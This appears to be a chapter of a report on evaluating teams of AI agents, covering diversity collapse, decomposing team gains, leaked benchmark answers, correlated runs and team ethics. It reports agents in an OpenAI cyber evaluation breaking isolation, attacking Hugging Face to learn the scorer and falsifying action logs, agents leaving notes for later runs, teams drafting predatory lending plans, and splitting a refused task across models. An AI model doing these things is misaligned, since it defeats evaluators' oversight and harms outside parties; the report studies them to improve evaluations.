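Telling agents to trust one another more could make them more likely to believe false reports. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent chose routes based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. When that scout lied most often, Sonnet models chose correctly about 62% of the time and Mythos 5 about 85%. An agent has to believe a lone teammate with a new fact, but not one whose reports conflict with everyone else's, and a general instruction to be more or less trusting can't achieve both.

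### Copies that make the same choice

Copies of one model with the same prompt and history assign the same probabilities to the possible next steps. Chance affects which step each copy takes, but if one option is much more likely than the others, most copies will choose it. This would explain why 18 of 30 agents gave their code branches the same name in Anthropic's game-building experiment.

Anthropic saw the same tendency elsewhere. Agents in a writing workshop could choose any subject, yet several in different runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When it asked each agent in a team to build something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

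This affects exploration first. Suppose a problem has five possible approaches, and a model chooses its favourite 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Five independent copies will try an average of

(1 − 0.4⁵) + 4 × (1 − 0.9⁵) = 2.6

different approaches. If the model had no favourite, they would try 3.4. When only one of the less popular approaches works, there is a 59% chance that none of the five copies tries it.

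Voting can also make errors more frequent. If a model picks the wrong one of two answers 60% of the time, a majority of five copies will be wrong 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 copies will be wrong 85% of the time.

#### Diversity collapse in research ideas

Discussion can narrow the range of ideas further. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had different kinds of teams write research proposals on 20 topics. Each kind of team held 50 separate discussions per topic, mostly using DeepSeek-V3, and each discussion produced one proposal.

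They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly different proposals a collection contains. It starts from a table of the similarities between all pairs of proposals. After dividing the table by the number of proposals, one finds its eigenvalues λ_i, which add up to 1, and calculates

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

If all the proposals are identical, the score is 1. If they form two groups of equal size, with identical proposals within each group and nothing in common between the groups, the eigenvalues are both 0.5 and the score is 2. Human experts agreed with the score in 87% of comparisons.

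Flat teams of agents playing junior researchers scored 8.08 for the variety of their proposals, while teams of experts from different fields scored 4.65. Teams with a senior leader also produced a narrow range. Seniority alone doesn't explain this, because senior agents produced more variety than junior ones in a flat discussion. Chen and colleagues attribute the narrow range to the combination of expertise and hierarchy. A model judge still rated the expert teams' proposals higher for overall quality, giving them 8.50 out of 10 and the junior teams' proposals 7.88.

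Increasing the team from three agents to seven raised the score only slightly, from about 3.1 to 3.3, as calculated from the reported score per agent.

#### How well do the remedies work?

One remedy is to have agents write down their ideas before they see anyone else's. In the same study, teams that did this started their discussions with the most varied ideas. When teams were split into subgroups, variety recovered later and agents criticised each other most persistently. However, subgroups reduced variety with o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, though this result is uncertain because the comparison also changed the agents' personas. GPT-5.1 produced a narrow range of ideas under every structure.

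The evidence for using subgroups is stronger on tasks that a program can score, where ten separate teams of ten did better than a single team of 100.

Another option is to mix models. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that this made agents' answers less alike. But Chen and colleagues found that the differences between team structures remained when teams mixed DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so mixing models doesn't remove the effect of a bad structure.

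Pappu and colleagues tested a mixed team of four models on Humanity's Last Exam. For 47.5% of the questions, at least one model was right, while the best model alone scored 29%. Some of that difference comes from having four attempts, which four copies of the best model would also have. The team scored only 28%, because its members had no good way to tell which of them was right. Mixed teams are therefore most useful when they also have a verifier.

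### Too much procedure

Agents can also spend so much effort coordinating that little work gets done. In an October 2026 test, researchers from Y Combinator and Olam Labs put 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents into the game Minecraft and gave them three hours to build a thriving civilisation. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports that zombies killed many of the agents on the first night. The agents then abandoned many of their ambitious plans and became cautious and bureaucratic. Four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to use one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat.

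The researchers said that this resembled what they had seen in teams of coding agents, but it is only an anecdote. The four agents spent 44 agent-minutes on the appointment, about 0.5% of the team's 9,000, and the report doesn't give the time spent on similar discussions. The zombies may also have done more damage than the bureaucracy, and the researchers didn't compare the team with a smaller one or a single agent.

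Communication was more useful in another game, where ten GPT-6.1 Sol agents played against ten Claude Opus 5.5 agents. A software fault stopped the agents from breaking blocks. The GPT agents found the cause and told one another how to work around the fault, while several Claude agents concluded that breaking blocks was impossible.

Agents can do worse when they have no procedure for coordinating. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to run jobs on a shared system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, but does not report testing this on the overloaded queue.

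A remedy for excess procedure also still needs testing. An experiment could let agents make low-stakes, reversible decisions, such as where to use a piece of bone meal, without asking anyone, and compare their progress with that of a team given the original instructions.

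## How much of a team's score is due to the model, the extra attempts and the communication?

On BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% alone and 93.3% as a team. Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier and weaker model, scored 84.3% alone and 88.5% as a team. A team of Opus 4.8 agents therefore did about as well as Mythos 5 alone, so a ranking that mixes single-agent and team scores can mislead. The trade publication R&D World, for example, printed both scores for each Claude model next to a single score of 84.4% for GPT-5.5, without saying how many agents produced it.

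### What the published pairs compare

The scores come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. The table adds an earlier pair for Claude Opus 4.6 and two teams of peers.

| Model | Arrangement | Token limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Single agent | 10 million | 88.0% |
| Mythos 5 | Ten peers | 1 million each | about 92.2% |
| Mythos 5 | Lead agent with any number of workers | 1 million each | 93.3% |
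| Opus 4.8 | Single agent | 10 million | 84.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | Five peers | 1 million each | 85.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | Orchestrator that waits for its workers | None for the orchestrator | 88.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | Single agent | 10 million | 83.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | Orchestrator that waits for its workers | 1 million for the orchestrator | 86.6% |

The two pairs at the start of this section each compare a single agent with a fixed token budget to a team with no overall limit. In the best Mythos 5 team, the lead agent could create as many workers as it liked, and each came with another million tokens. In the best Opus 4.8 team, the orchestrator's own budget was unlimited. Anthropic first reported that budget as one million tokens and corrected the figure six days later.

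The single agent and the team also differed in their tools and context. The single Opus 4.8 agent could search the web itself, and the scaffold summarised its history whenever it reached 200,000 tokens. The orchestrator could only create workers, each of which started with an empty context. Fresh contexts might help even without communication between agents, because a summary can leave out a useful clue.

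The comparison with ten Mythos 5 peers is fairer because their token limits add up to the single agent's 10 million. According to Anthropic, the peers scored 4.2 points higher, and with 1,266 questions, that difference is unlikely to be chance. But they may still have used more tokens than the single agent. Anthropic reports that token use rose with the number of agents, and it had found that a single Opus 4.6 agent stops well short of its limit on most questions. The comparison also doesn't include ten independent agents with a million tokens each. BrowseComp answers are short, so a program could have counted the agents' votes.

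On ProgramBench, the program-rebuilding benchmark, a team of five Mythos 5 agents finished 7.9 points above a single agent and reached a score of 60% about 3.2 times as fast. But each agent had a limit of one million tokens, so the team had five times the single agent's budget. Five independent agents would have been a natural comparison. Agents can run the original program and check their own version against it, which gives them a rough way to choose the best of five attempts.

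#### How much depends on the single agent's scaffold

A team can also look good because the single agent it is compared with has a poor scaffold. On BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, Anthropic gave a single Opus 4.5 agent a way to save notes outside its context window. Its score rose 5.3 points, from 67.6% to 72.9%, though each figure comes from one run. Mythos 5 gained as much on BrowseComp from using a team.

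The grading prompt also affects the score. When Anthropic regraded GPT-5's existing answers to the same questions with a different prompt, the score rose from 70.1% to 72.9%. A gain of two or three points from a team therefore means little unless both arrangements had the same grader and their scaffolds were developed with similar effort.

A comparison between systems can hide the separate effects of the model, the extra attempts and the communication. On WebArena, a test of tasks on simulated websites, Opus 4.6 alone averaged 68.0%, and the best multi-agent system in Anthropic's table, WebTactix, scored 74.3%. Anthropic warns that the two scores aren't directly comparable, partly because many of the top systems use prompts written for particular websites. Anthropic also ran Opus 4.6 five times on each task, and at least one attempt succeeded on 74.0% of tasks. With a perfect way of choosing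 between attempts, five separate runs of Opus 4.6 would have nearly matched WebTactix.

### One orchestrator with weaker or equal workers

When a team contains two different models, it is harder to tell which model's ability the score measures. Anthropic tested this in November 2025 on an internal set of difficult search questions. Of Anthropic's three models, Haiku is the smallest and Opus is the largest.

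| Orchestrator | Workers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Opus 4.5 alone | 74.8% |
| Opus 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | 87.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | 85.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | 92.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | 66.5% |

In the team that scored 87.0%, Opus was the orchestrator. It divided up the questions and combined the reports but couldn't search, so Haiku did all of the searching. The team scored 12.2 points more than Opus alone, but this result is for the two models together, so a table of results should name both.

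The orchestrator seems to have mattered more than the workers. Replacing Sonnet with Opus as the orchestrator of Sonnet workers raised the score by 18.9 points. With Opus as the orchestrator, changing the workers changed the score by at most 6.9 points, and Haiku workers did slightly better than the more capable Sonnet workers. An orchestrator on this test has to break a question into searches and reconcile conflicting answers, so its mistakes affect everything the workers do.

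This pattern may not hold for other tasks. In Cohere's coding experiments, cheap workers were useful for investigating a program but lowered the score when they wrote its code. The search test also does not show how much of the gain came from extra computation, because the orchestrator's workers ran in parallel and probably used far more tokens than Opus alone.

Mixed teams are also important for safety testing, because tests of each model on its own would miss what the models can do together. If a strong model refuses to carry out a dangerous task, a user might ask it to plan harmless-looking parts of the task and have a weaker, less restricted model carry them out.

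### Splitting a team's gain into two parts

If a program can score the results, a team's gain over a single agent splits into two measurable parts. Let S be the average score of one agent, B the expected best score of k independent agents, and T the average score of a team of k. Then

T − S = (B − S) + (T − B)

B − S is the gain from making k attempts and keeping the best. T − B is what the team adds to that. We can call this the effect of communication for short, though it also includes side effects such as time spent reading messages.

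*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* compares a single Qwen3.8-27B agent with ten independent agents and a team of ten. On Graph Node Classification, agents had to train a model that sorts the points of a network into categories, and could submit it for a score every two minutes. The single agent averaged 52.1, the best of the ten independent agents 69.1, and the team 79.0. Extra attempts therefore account for 17.0 of the 26.9 points the team gained over a single agent, or 63%, and communication for the other 9.9.

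The table repeats the calculation for five other tasks. The scales differ, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

| Task | One agent | Best of ten | Team of ten | Gain from extra attempts | Gain from communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph Node Classification | 52.1 | 69.1 | 79.0 | 17.0 | 9.9 |
| Formal proof | 3.5 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 8.7 | 11.0 |
| Speeding up an image network | 3.58 | 5.65 | 6.74 | 2.07 | 1.09 |
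| Attacking a web browser | 3.75 | 4.98 | 5.40 | 1.23 | 0.42 |
| Placing advertisements | 62.0 | 74.5 | 74.3 | 12.5 | −0.2 |
| Finding groundwater pollution | 49.1 | 79.9 | 76.5 | 30.8 | −3.4 |

The formal proof is the only one of the study's 12 tasks where communication contributed more than the extra attempts. Comparing a team with one agent would have credited the team with the whole gain on every task. On the groundwater task, a loss of 3.4 points would have looked like a gain of 27.4.

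The gain from extra attempts depends on how much the agents' results vary. Single agents' scores on Graph Node Classification had a standard deviation of 11.8 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten attempts should beat the average by about 1.54 standard deviations, or 18.2 points, which is close to the measured gain of 17.0. A model that produces almost the same result every time gains little from more attempts, which leaves more room for communication to help if better results are possible.

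#### Where the model comes in

The model affects all three figures, so the team's score can't be split into 52.1 points from the model (the single agent's score) and 26.9 from the team. When the researchers repeated Graph Node Classification with the stronger DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams and independent agents tied at every budget. The 9.9 points from communication therefore apply to Qwen agents using this forum on this task, and agents using another model may gain nothing from communicating.

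To measure the model's effect, an evaluator has to change the model and keep the arrangement the same. Anthropic's search for software flaws allows a rough comparison. The team of Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws, and Anthropic reports that a team of Opus 4.8 agents with the same forum and prompt found 41. The teams may have used different numbers of tokens, but a more than sixfold difference is hard to explain by that alone.

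#### How certain is the split?

On Graph Node Classification, the teams' scores had a standard deviation of 8.5 points over ten runs, so the standard error of their average is 8.5/√10 = 2.7 points. Even if the independent agents' score of 69.1 were exact, a 95% confidence interval for the estimated 9.9-point gain from communication would run from about 4 to 16 points. Communication very probably helped on this task, but the estimate could be off by more than half.

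### When no program can score the attempts

The best of ten independent agents reached 69.1 because a program could pick out the best result. Nobody has such a program for a market analysis or a legal opinion, so a real user couldn't reach the score B on those tasks. The right replacement for B is the score of whatever method the user could apply to the same ten attempts.

A majority vote is enough to choose among short answers. For longer ones, another agent running on the same model can read all ten attempts and choose one, and its tokens count towards the budget. The evaluator still needs reliable marks, perhaps from human experts, to compare the arrangements, but the agent that chooses mustn't see those marks.

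A user who has no way to choose between attempts has to pick one at random, so extra attempts don't raise the expected score above the single agent's average. On WebArena, Opus 4.6's five attempts would score 68.0% with random choice and 74.0% with perfect choice. Using a judge that recovered half of the difference would give 71.0%, which a team of five should have to beat.

The choice of baseline can make a team look better or worse. A team of five that scored 72% on WebArena, for example, would lose to perfect selection (74.0%) by two points but beat the imperfect judge by one. If the judge is the best method users have, the team is the better choice. A researcher who wants to know whether the agents discovered anything by talking should still compare the team with perfect selection, because that score shows that the separate attempts already contained the correct solutions.

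The team's score needs the same treatment. In the parallel-teams study, a team's score was the score of its members' best submission, so the scoring program in effect chose the team's answer too. Without a scorer, the members have to agree on one answer. In the experiments with expert agents, teams sometimes settled on a compromise even though one member had the right answer.

### A procedure for comparing a team with its alternatives

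A useful comparison needs four arrangements. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* contains a small example with all four, again on Graph Node Classification.

| Arrangement | Agent-hours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for 6 hours | 6 | 52.0 |
| One agent for 12 hours | 12 | 52.7 |
| Better of two independent agents, 6 hours each | 12 | 57.6 |
| Team of two, 6 hours each | 12 | 57.4 |

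The team scored 5.4 points more than the single six-hour agent. Giving that agent the team's whole budget would have added only 0.7 points, so the extra hours alone don't explain the team's lead. A second independent attempt would have added 5.6 points, so communication contributed nothing measurable at this team size. In teams of ten, it added 9.9 points.

The six-hour figures were recorded halfway through 12-hour runs, and agents that knew they had only six hours might have planned differently. A proper test would set a six-hour deadline and tell each agent about it.

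#### Setting the budget

An evaluator should state the limits on tokens, money and elapsed time, and record what each arrangement used. No single comparison can hold all three equal, because one agent can't use as many tokens as a team in the same time. It therefore makes sense to run one comparison at equal cost, with the single agent taking as long as it needs, and another at equal elapsed time. The first matters most to a user with a small budget, and the second to a user with a deadline. Anthropic reports that in the Mythos 5 tests on BrowseComp, three agents were 2.2 times as fast as one, while teams of five and ten were both 2.7 times as fast.

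#### Tools and information

All the arrangements should have access to the same tools, documents and instructions about the task. For example, if the team's prompt recommends checking the result, the single agent's prompt should too. Better instructions alone raised the scores of Cohere's single agents by 5.6 points.

Teams also tend to get more feedback than a single agent. If each agent can submit a solution every two minutes, a team of ten can learn ten scores in that time and a single agent only one, so comparing the two is not a fair test of communication. A fair test compares the team with ten independent agents, which receive as many scores in total but each see only their own.

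#### Counting runs and reporting the spread

Each run of a team is one sample, however many agents the team has, so ten runs of a ten-agent team give ten results. Counting each of the 100 agents as a separate result would shrink the standard error on Graph Node Classification from 2.7 points to 0.85 and make chance differences look significant.

Enough runs can be very expensive. If two arrangements each have a standard deviation of σ, detecting a true difference of δ with the usual standards (80% power at the 5% level) takes about

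n = 15.7 × σ²/δ²

runs of each. With σ = 8.5 and δ = 5, that is about 45. Forty-five teams of ten working for 12 hours use 5,400 agent-hours, for one arrangement on one task. The largest teams in the study were harder still to repeat. A single run of 100 agents on one graphics-processor task occupied 140 high-end processors at once for 12 hours, which explains why the researchers ran so few. It is cheaper to use a benchmark with hundreds of short tasks, where each task provides a separate result, but such tasks may give a team little to discover.

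An average can also hide large differences between questions. On the easier half of BrowseComp, where earlier Claude models were right at least half the time, a ten-agent Mythos 5 team worked at 0.8 times the speed of a single agent on the typical question. But it answered all of those questions in half the total time the single agent took, because it was much faster on the few that took longest. A user with one easy question would care about the speed on the typical question.

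### Testing what a determined user could achieve

Some tests are meant to show how much harm a model could enable, so average performance matters less than what a skilled and patient user could get out of it. Evaluators therefore try to bring out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. A test of one agent will miss a dangerous ability that appears only when several agents work together.

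In the parallel-teams study's browser task, for example, agents tried to exploit a flaw that the browser's developers had patched in 2024, and the researchers scored them on a series of 16 milestones. A single Qwen agent scored 3.75 on average. The expected best score among 100 independent agents was 6.00, and the best score among ten teams of ten was 7.00. The researchers conclude that evaluations of single agents "may understate what parallel teams can do".

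Most of this understatement came from the number of attempts. Running one hundred attempts added 2.25 milestones, and organising the agents into teams added one more. An evaluator who can't build and test teams could therefore still correct much of the error by running many independent agents. The choice of model mattered more than the number of attempts or the use of teams. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, independent agents did better than teams until both reached the last milestone.

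Repeated attempts are particularly useful to an attacker who can check the results. Someone trying to break into a computer can see whether an attempt worked, but someone designing a chemical process may need weeks of laboratory work to find out, so ten candidate designs could be little better than one. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether the imagined user can tell which attempts worked, as well as how much money and time the user has.

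#### Why a failed team doesn't show that a model is safe

How a team compares with a single agent depends heavily on the team's design, so finding that one team does no better than a single agent doesn't show that teams make no difference. On three tasks, replacing a shared forum with a manager made Qwen teams worse than independent agents. With Opus 4.8 on BrowseComp, the orchestrator's team scored 3.1 points more than the five peers, though the orchestrator also had no token limit.

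The best design can also change from one model to the next. Anthropic got its highest BrowseComp score with Opus 4.8 from an orchestrator that waits for its workers, and with Mythos 5 from a lead agent that keeps working while its long-lived workers run. At every level of accuracy, at least one of the two designs without waiting needed less time and fewer tokens than the orchestrator that waited. Mythos 5 may be better at managing workers that run on their own, but Anthropic had also removed a limit of 20 workers that applied to the Opus 4.8 version, and that may explain the improvement instead.

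A team's score therefore shows what at least one arrangement can achieve, and a better one may exist. Trying several designs can help find a better one, but the highest score among them will tend to be too high. Suppose five designs are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2.7 points. The design that scores highest will, on average, look about 3 points better than it is, by luck. The evaluator should choose a design on practice tasks and measure it on new ones. Plotting the score against the budget also helps, because if the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, a user with a larger budget could score higher.

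None of this gives a true upper bound, so developers have to leave a margin between the scores they measure and the level they consider dangerous. When Anthropic evaluated Opus 4.5, it asked whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. None of the 18 employees it surveyed thought so, and Anthropic agreed, but it added that models with highly effective scaffolding might not be far from that threshold. In the same evaluation, Anthropic used the highest score from any version of the model it had saved during training. Developers could do the same with scaffolds and use the highest score from any arrangement.

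Anthropic now tests teams regularly and lists multi-agent orchestration among its evaluations of Claude Opus 5. But its published team comparisons for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 cover web search and programming. The 45-agent search for software flaws is closer to a test of dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't isolate the effect of teamwork.

### What a time horizon means for a team

Another common measure of capability is the time horizon, which the research organisation METR introduced in 2025. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete tasks and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a time horizon of four hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The hours describe the difficulty of the task, and the model may finish much sooner.

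A team has a longer horizon than a single agent if it succeeds on tasks that the single agent usually fails. If the team completes a four-hour task in 20 minutes and the single agent completes it in two hours, the team is faster, but that doesn't give it a longer horizon.

Extra attempts can also lengthen a horizon. METR's method fits a curve to the successes and failures, in which the chance of success p falls with the length of the task t:

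p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the horizon and b controls how steeply success falls. Suppose ten independent agents attempt each task and a perfect checker picks out any success. The group succeeds half the time when

1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.5

which gives p = 6.7%. With b = 1, a single agent has that chance on tasks 13.9 times as long as its horizon. If h is four hours, the ten agents would have a horizon of 56 hours without exchanging a word. A team of ten with a horizon of 40 hours would look ten times as capable as one agent and still be worse than ten separate attempts.

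In practice the increase would be much smaller, because agents tend to fail on the same tasks. If each attempt by Opus 4.6 had an independent 68% chance of success on every WebArena task, at least one of five attempts would succeed on 99.7% of tasks. The measured figure was 74.0%. Without a reliable checker, the extra attempts might not lengthen the horizon at all. Reports of a team's horizon should therefore also give the horizon of the same number of agents working independently, with the same method of choosing between their answers.

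A task's length in human hours also doesn't show whether the work can be divided. A 40-hour task may be one long chain of steps, each of which depends on the last, or 40 separate one-hour jobs. A team can split the separate jobs among agents that could never complete the long chain.

A team that splits a 40-hour task into one-hour jobs still needs a way to catch mistakes. If each job has a 95% chance of success, all 40 succeed only 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰). If a reliable checker finds every failure and another agent retries it once with the same chance of success, each job succeeds 99.75% of the time and all 40 succeed about 90% of the time. The team's horizon is then much longer, although no agent in it has become better at long tasks.

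It would therefore help if team evaluations reported both the total hours a person would need for each task and the hours the longest chain of dependent steps would take. For the separate jobs above, these are 40 hours and one hour, while for the single chain both are 40 hours. A team that does well only when the second number is small can do a lot of work, but it hasn't shown that it can complete a long project in which each decision depends on earlier ones.

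## What changes in a test when the agents can communicate?

Benchmark scores usually rest on the assumptions that a correct answer shows the agent solved the problem, that each run is an independent sample, and that an agent behaves the same way in a team as it does alone. Each of these assumptions can fail when agents can share information.

### Correct answers from leaked pages

If the answer to a BrowseComp question has leaked onto a web page, an agent can find that page and skip the research. In March 2026, Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp scores for Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved detection method flagged "unintended solutions".

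| | Best single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged answers, out of 1,266 | 3 (0.24%) | 11 (0.87%) |
| Correction | All 3 marked wrong | Leaks blocked and questions rerun; 8 of 11 still correct |
| Score before | 83.97% | 86.81% |
| Score after | 83.73% | 86.57% |

The team's rate was 3.7 times the single agent's, but the two counts may not be comparable. The single agent's three flagged answers were ones that an earlier check had missed, so its full total could be higher. The numbers are also small. If both arrangements were equally exposed to leaks, 14 flagged answers would still split at least as unevenly as 11 to 3 about 6% of the time.

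Both scores fell by 0.24 points, or three questions, although Anthropic gave only the team a second chance at its flagged questions. If Anthropic had marked all 11 of the team's flagged answers wrong, the team's score would have been 85.94% and its lead 2.2 points instead of 2.8. The leaks changed the scores very little here, but the choice of correction matters when the gain from using a team is only two or three points.

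Teams can be expected to encounter more leaks because they open more pages. Suppose one page in 100,000 gives away the answer to a question. An agent that opens 100 pages has about a 0.1% chance of finding such a page, and a team that opens 1,000 has about a 1% chance. Ten independent agents opening 100 pages each would also have about a 1% chance that one of them finds it, but the other nine could outvote that agent in a majority vote, whereas in a team it can tell the others the answer.

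Communication also makes a leak harder to trace. A worker may report the answer without saying it came from a leaked page, and the orchestrator's transcript then looks like ordinary research. A reviewer has to follow the answer back through the workers' transcripts to find the source.

#### Blocking and detecting leaks

For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, Anthropic blocked known sources of leaks in both the search tool and the tool that opens pages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read every transcript, and people checked the ones it flagged. This missed three cases, which a better detection method found later. A team also writes more than a single agent, so reading every transcript takes more work.

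*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) concludes that research agents' strong results are partly due to leaked answers. It recommends that all agents search the same closed collection of documents, and that developers publish their agents' queries and the pages retrieved. BrowseComp-Plus already uses a fixed collection. However, someone has to build the collection and check it for leaks, and the test no longer measures how well agents cope with the live web.

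### Runs that share a discovery

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a cyber evaluation and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

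Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any of their tasks. They believed they couldn't use these answers because the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR understands that OpenAI hadn't implemented this check, so the answers would have passed. One discovery could therefore have made many failures look like successes.

Sharing can also lead an evaluator to underestimate what the agents can do. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to run risky experiments for the group, and an evaluator might count those runs as ordinary failures.

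#### What sharing does to a success rate

Suppose that each of 100 agents has a 2% chance of finding a trick that solves the task, and that no agent can succeed without it. If the agents are isolated, about two will succeed. If they can communicate, and the first to find the trick tells the rest in time, all 100 succeed whenever at least one finds it. The probability of that is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87

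The expected success rate rises from 2% to 87%, but no single experiment will show 87%. It will show either 100% or 0%.

The usual standard error for a success rate p measured in n runs is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

When all 100 agents succeed, p is 1 and the formula gives a standard error of zero. But the evaluator has observed only one group once, and a repeat of the whole experiment would have a 13% chance of producing no successes.

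Sharing is usually less complete than this. For n runs that come in groups of average size m, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses a version of the formula with which Bertalanič and Fortuna counted independent answers:

effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the outcomes of runs within each group have a correlation of ρ = 0.1, 100 runs in groups of 10 provide about as much information as 53 independent runs, and 100 runs in groups of 25 provide about as much as 29. If all 100 runs are connected, they provide about as much as nine. A measured success rate of 60% would then have a margin of error of about 32 percentage points, compared with 10 for 100 independent runs.

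#### Correcting the error bars

An evaluator who knows which runs were connected can use a clustered standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives this formula for benchmark questions that come in groups, and it also applies to groups of runs:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄))

Here, s_ic is the score of run i in group c, and s̄ is the average of all scores. The second term takes every pair of runs within a group and multiplies their differences from s̄. If runs in the same group tend to succeed or fail together, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. If all runs in a group always have the same result, the group counts as one observation.

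The correction needs many separate groups. When all the runs belong to one group, the second term is negative and cancels almost all of SE², so the formula gives an error near zero even though the runs amount to a single observation. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups. It notes that with only 11 to 20, tests designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time.

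Fifty separate groups of ten would take 500 agents. A Bayesian model can make better use of fewer groups because it starts with an assumption about how much their success rates are likely to differ. In simulations with grouped questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that only this kind of model gave intervals that contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size tested. But the model's results depend partly on that assumption, especially when there are very few groups.

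Leaving out the connected runs would have biased the result of the OpenAI evaluation. The agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually received tasks that were impossible by mistake, so the remaining tasks would have been easier on average. Rerunning the same tasks with proper isolation avoids this problem but means paying for them twice.

#### Keeping runs apart

Agents can affect one another even when they run at different times. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) cites a case from the UK AI Security Institute in which one agent left instructions and files that later runs found and used. It argues that evaluators should treat runs as separate only when they have evidence that no relevant route connects them. Otherwise, they should group the connected runs or include the connection in their analysis.

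Some of the ways agents can communicate are easy to overlook. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), one agent read another's unfinished solution through storage that the two runs shared. Without being asked, agents also wrote memory notes addressed to future runs. The paper recommends giving each run a fresh copy of the working files and no access to other runs' work, rather than telling agents not to look.

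*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) examined 14 evaluation set-ups in public code repositories. One set-up, for WebArena, used the same websites and accounts for different runs, so changes made in one run could in principle be visible in another, although the software limits which tasks can run together. A retail benchmark avoided this problem by creating fresh data for every trial.

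Fresh environments take computing power and setup time. They also can't isolate agents that need the live internet, where one agent can post something that another later reads. An easy check would be to put a unique, harmless phrase in one run and search the other transcripts for it. Finding the phrase would prove that the runs were connected, but its absence wouldn't prove that they were separate. Evaluators could also run a sample of tasks one at a time in fresh environments and see whether the success rate falls.

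Investigating after the fact is expensive. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR says were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions.

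The transcripts weren't fully reliable, because agents had falsified part of the record of their actions in about 7% of those METR examined. The cases METR found were small tests, but it couldn't rule out larger cases that were harder to detect. Evaluators therefore need to keep a record that the agents can't change and have someone read it.

### When a team behaves worse than its members

Developers usually test a model's conduct one agent at a time. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the results hold when several copies of the model work together. The researchers, most of them from Anthropic and the research training programme MATS, gave 12 simulated tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model.

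In ten of the tasks, a consultancy had to write a business plan, and each task was based on conduct that a US federal agency had penalised. The other two tasks required software. One program had to recommend news articles from a collection that included misinformation, and the other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

Each result received a business score and an ethics score. For the consultancy, language models judged the plan's value to the client and how well it followed the principles in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published description of how its models should behave. For the software, the business score was based on article views or cost per patient, and the ethics score on the share of misinformation or missed sepsis cases.

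In one task, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25%. It noted that its most profitable customers were often poorer households and members of minority communities, who paid more in fees and took longer to repay. In the paper's example, a single Claude Opus 4.1 agent refused to target these customers and proposed fairer loans. It scored 2 out of 7 for business and 7 out of 7 for ethics. A team proposed targeting areas with household incomes below $45,000 and preparing documents to defend the plan to regulators. It scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

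The table shows the average difference in score between teams and single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1. A positive number means the team scored higher.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommendation | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

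#### Is the difference real?

Single agents refused more often than teams, and a refusal gets a high ethics score. But refusals account for only about 22% of the difference on the consultancy tasks. Without the refusals, single agents still scored 2.27 points higher on the seven-point ethics scale.

People also rated 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a team had written them. They gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, a somewhat smaller difference than the model judges found on the same proposals (0.85 and 0.42). The raters weren't ethics specialists. Only one person rated each proposal, so the study couldn't measure how much raters would agree.

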